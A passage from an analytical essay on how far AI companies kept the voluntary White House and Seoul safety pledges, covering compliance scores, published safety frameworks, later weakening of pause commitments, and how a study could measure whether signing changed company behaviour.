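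A company's silence is much stronger evidence that it did not keep a promise when it has no reason for secrecy. A company that pays outsiders to report faults has every reason to tell them so, yet eight companies scored zero on that promise, and the average score was 34 per cent. Silence is stronger evidence still on public reporting, because there the companies had promised to publish. All sixteen described what their models could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had published safety evaluations that satisfied the scorers. Describing a model's abilities also advertises it, while a safety evaluation may contain bad news. The companies were most reliable where keeping the promise also helped them sell. This fits a general concern for safety less well than it fits the view that they signed because they already did much of what was asked.

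The average on watermarking was 92 per cent, the highest of the eight commitments, partly because companies that made no audio or images got full marks. A company that scored 11 points out of 30, including four awarded this way, would have scored 7 out of 26 without them, or 27 per cent instead of 37. Among the eight companies that did make audio or image models, the average was still about 84 per cent, so companies did do the new work that Andrew Ng had singled out in 2023. This fits the reputation view, which predicts that companies will do work that outsiders can easily check.

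That view implies more broadly that companies neglect whatever outsiders can't see. These scores can't test this, because a practice outsiders can't see scores zero whether or not the company follows it.

Yes-or-no marks also don't measure quality. OpenAI got full marks for rewarding outsiders who report faults, but in July 2024 Transformer reported that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with the models themselves. OpenAI may have widened the programme later, or the two assessments may have used different standards. The company also got full marks for testing, but Transformer cited a Washington Post article in which a whistleblower said OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o through in a week. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger named in the pledge. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which it regarded as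 a possible precursor to self-copying.

Companies' own accounts of their compliance are no more reliable. Meta claimed that publishing material on its models fulfilled its promise to share information about risks with other companies or governments. Wang and colleagues gave it no credit, because keeping that promise has to involve more than telling the public.

### Why the first signatories scored higher

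The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6 per cent. The two-month difference is unlikely to explain this gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months to publish before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices were closer to the promises. Early joiners of the Climate Challenge also did better than late ones.

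However, all six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024 had signed in July. They averaged 74.4 per cent. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the forum, scored 37 per cent, below the September average. If signing early raised scores, or reliably identified careful companies, Inflection should have scored higher. But it is only one company, and an unusual one, because Microsoft had hired its chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024.

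Membership of the forum may have helped directly, since the forum published guidance on how to carry out safety commitments and belonging to it was the main way to earn the point for sharing information about risks. But that point adds only 3.3 percentage points to a company's score, and the gap between members and the other ten companies was almost 34 percentage points. Company size doesn't explain the gap well either, since Apple and Nvidia were among the most valuable companies in the world and scored 13 and 50 per cent.

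A more likely explanation is that the six all build and sell advanced general-purpose models, the business the promises cover. Palantir and Salesforce had less to test and report. Wang and colleagues doubt that one text suited all sixteen companies. The scores therefore reflect how careful a company was, how much it published and how well the promises fitted its business. No statistical method could separate the effects of early signing, forum membership and line of business, because there are only sixteen companies and the three factors overlap almost perfectly.

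The July text covered fewer models than the September one, but Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024 regardless of which wording applied. A July signatory could therefore lose a point for something it had not promised to do for that model.

### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

The Seoul pledge is easier to check because its main promise was to publish a safety framework by a set date. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. An early copy of METR's tally lists eleven published frameworks, with Nvidia among the companies that had not yet published. Nvidia had done so by March 2025, bringing the total to twelve, and METR's count was still twelve that December.

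| Signatories | Safety framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Published before the Seoul summit |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI | Published by about the deadline (xAI only in draft) |
| Nvidia | Published by March 2025 |
| IBM, Samsung | Published a related document that METR does not count |
| 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | None by December 2025 |

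Twelve of the twenty signatories complied, a rate of 60 per cent, but that figure includes companies that had nothing left to do. Among the sixteen original signatories, the three that already had a framework kept it. Six others had made the White House promises but had no framework, and four of them published one. Of the seven that had neither, only three did. Companies complied less often the more they had to add, as would be expected if companies sign pledges to do what they already do. The groups are tiny, and one more framework in the last group would have raised its rate from 43 to 57 per cent.

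The most recent evidence on the missing companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. It graded nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Mistral still had no published framework, sixteen months after the deadline. Mistral has also signed the EU Code, under which it may owe the AI Office a framework, so it may have written one that the public can't read. An unpublished framework would not satisfy the Seoul promise, which was to publish one. Inflection's failure to publish is easier to excuse because it had largely stopped trying to build the most advanced models.

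### What the frameworks contain

A company could meet the deadline with a document that left out much of what it had promised. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) announced that most signatories had not fulfilled every component of the pledge. It named Meta and xAI alongside Mistral, although Meta had published a full framework and Mistral had published nothing. Most signatories did fall short by that standard, but in very different ways.

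Of the twelve texts METR compared in March 2025, nine had capability thresholds, eight had conditions for halting deployment and seven had conditions for halting development. Only six of the twenty signatories had frameworks with all three of these core elements of the Seoul pledge: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. By December, xAI had added conditions for halting deployment and Nvidia had added conditions for halting development, but still only six companies had all three. Cohere had none of the three, and its framework dealt mainly with risks to its business customers, such as insecure code.

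*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied a much stricter standard, scoring how far each framework committed the company to 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. No signatory had promised to meet those industries' standards, so the low scores don't show broken promises. But the field's youth can't fully explain them, because a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

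The study's remarks on wording are more relevant to the pledge. Most companies wrote "may consider" or "as appropriate" about steps as serious as pausing development, and often it was unclear who would decide. Meta's framework limited some of its security measures to what was "commercially practicable". Such wording makes it hard for an outsider to show that a company has broken its promise. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, which is close to what the Seoul thresholds were meant to do. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for a company's own planning than for holding it to account.

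These scores, like those of Wang and colleagues, are based on documents, and a company may do more than it writes down, or less. Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that their frameworks were substantially implemented, but nobody outside the companies has confirmed this.

### Promises that companies later weakened

A count of published frameworks also doesn't capture how companies later changed them. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Anthropic's change, in February 2026, was the most public. One of the institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI's revised framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour, and that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its commitment to pause. Axios' *AI companies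 retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

Whether these changes break the Seoul pledge depends on which part of it one applies. The pledge lets companies revise their approach if they explain why, but its promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't control has no exception for competitors. A company that makes the pause conditional on what its rivals do still has a framework, but without its most demanding promise. Mistral never wrote a promise to pause. The four companies that made these changes were among the six whose frameworks had contained every core element, so by mid-2026 the number that still matched the Seoul text was probably smaller than METR's tables suggest.

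Companies have kept updating their frameworks since the summit, though they might have neglected them if they had written them only for publicity. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, five of them from 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published fuller versions, and connects this with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. If that is right, the law has led companies to maintain the documents, but they have cut the promises to pause, which the law does not clearly require.

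### Whether treaties constrain states or only screen them

A company that keeps its promise may do so because it signed, or it may have already planned to act that way and signed for that reason. Political scientists debated the same question in 2005 about Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's agreement, under which countries promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Countries may put off accepting the article, and many did for decades. In 2000, Beth Simmons had found that countries that accepted it were less likely to impose restrictions, and she took this as evidence that the legal commitment restrained them.

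In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein replied that the countries which accepted the article were different to begin with. The Fund encouraged countries to remove their restrictions before accepting, so acceptance partly reflected what they had already done. Controlling for income, trade and other recorded differences doesn't solve this, because the most important factor may be unrecorded, such as a government's determination to open its economy. She therefore modeled the decision to accept and the later conduct together. If countries that looked unlikely to accept but did also complied unusually well, some hidden factor was probably behind both. Once she allowed for such factors, the commitment itself seemed to have little effect.

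Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied to von Stein in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They accepted that selection was a real problem but pointed out that a treaty can both screen countries and constrain them, so evidence of screening is not evidence that it fails to constrain. They also objected that von Stein's method relied on strong assumptions about how the hidden factors were distributed. When they instead compared countries that had accepted the article with others that had looked about equally likely to accept but had not, most of the effect remained.

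Neither method is clearly better. Matching similar countries removes only the differences that researchers have measured, and von Stein argued that the important ones are unmeasured. Her method can deal with those, but only if its assumptions are correct, which nobody can check directly. Both sides had decades of records on well over a hundred countries, including many that accepted late or not at all.

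AI pledges pose the same problem, and there is far less data on them. A company's concern for safety is the kind of hidden factor von Stein had in mind, since it could lead the company both to sign and to test its models.

The best evidence that signing changed what companies did is the timing of the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul. Of the seven original signatories that wrote one after the summit, six published it in February 2025, within days of the deadline. If they had acted only out of concern for safety, or because good practice was gradually spreading, they would have published over many months. The EU's AI Act was also coming, but its duties for these companies did not begin until August 2025. So the pledge probably caused several companies to publish a framework when they did, and perhaps to write one at all. It is much less clear that the pledge changed how they tested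 their models, because a company can write a framework for a summit by describing practices it already has.

### What companies did without signing

If signing changes behaviour, companies that didn't sign should lag behind similar ones that did. Signatories of the White House pledge scored higher than other companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 grades, but other differences between the two groups could explain the whole gap even if the pledge had no effect. Of the nine companies it graded, the four that had signed (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta) took the first four places, with an average of 2.07 on a scale where 4 is an A. The other five averaged 0.64. Three of those five are Chinese and one is French, while all the White House signatories had large American operations. The fifth, xAI, launched in the month of the first signing. The signatories were also mostly older, richer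 and further ahead.

The Seoul pledge allows a closer comparison because, among four companies at a similar stage, Zhipu and Mistral signed it and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. None of the four has published a safety framework. On safety frameworks, the institute's reviewers gave Zhipu and Alibaba a D- and Mistral and DeepSeek an F. Overall scores averaged 0.61 for the two signatories and 0.67 for the other two. The reviewers gave some credit for signing safety commitments, so any effect of that credit should have favored the signatories.

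On this evidence, signing at Seoul made no visible difference to these companies. But four companies are too few to establish much, and DeepSeek is an imperfect example of a company that made no such pledge, because it accepted similar promises in China. The institute also attributes much of the Chinese companies' grades to Chinese regulation, which applies to both Zhipu and Alibaba.

Other companies adopted the promised practices before signing, as von Stein would expect. Magic published its safety framework in the summer of 2024 and joined the Seoul pledge the following February. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published their frameworks before the summit.

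Many organisations that never signed the White House pledge also did some of what it promised. All sixteen signatories got a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. More than 200 organisations had joined that consortium, and most of them had never signed the pledge. If Wang and colleagues had also scored a few of these non-signatories, this indicator would have shown no difference between them and the signatories.

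### The study that nobody has done

Wang and colleagues scored signatories once, after they had signed. To find out what signing changed, researchers would have to score both signatories and comparable companies that never signed, using the same indicators before and after the signing. They would then subtract the change among the non-signatories from the change among the signatories.

Suppose the sixteen signatories would have averaged 35 per cent in early 2023, 18 points below their average of 53 per cent at the end of 2024. If similar companies outside the pledge rose from 30 to 42 per cent over the same period, something that affected every company, such as pressure from customers or the spread of better tests, probably caused 12 of those 18 points. The estimated effect of signing would be the remaining 6 points, or about two indicators out of 30.

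This method works only if the two groups would have improved at the same pace without the pledge. Researchers could partly check that by scoring both groups at a third, earlier date, such as the middle of 2022. If the future signatories were already improving faster, the method would overstate the pledge's effect. April 2023 would also be a safer date for the "before" score than July, because the White House met the heads of several AI companies in May and some may have started to prepare for a pledge then.

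Finding companies for the comparison is harder. Mistral and xAI both started in 2023, so they have no earlier record to score. Databricks, Midjourney and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer of language models, are candidates, but none is much like Google. Apple could serve as a non-signatory for the period before it signed in July 2024. Non-signatories may also have copied what signatories did, which would make the pledge look less effective than it was.

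Even a careful study might not detect the 6-point effect in the example. If companies' gains typically differed from the average by about 15 points, a comparison of sixteen signatories with eight other companies would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Researchers would do better to test whether signatories improved more on practices named in the pledge than on similar ones it left out. The White House text, for example, included publishing safety tests but not describing training data. Each company would then serve as its own comparison, so it would matter less that no other company closely resembles Google.

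Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators, already covers some of this and has had more than one edition. The first came out in October 2023, three months after the first signing, so it also lacks a baseline from before the pledges. Like Wang and colleagues, it measures disclosure. If a pledge led companies to publish more about unchanged practices, it would look like a success on either set of indicators. To rule that out, researchers would need evidence from inside the companies, such as how many people tested each model and how long they had before its release.

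Researchers would have to base the earlier scores on archived web pages, because companies take documents down, as Anthropic did with its list of White House promises. Extending the study beyond 2025 would not help much, because a large non-signatory that adopts a safety framework today may be doing so because California's SB 53 requires it.
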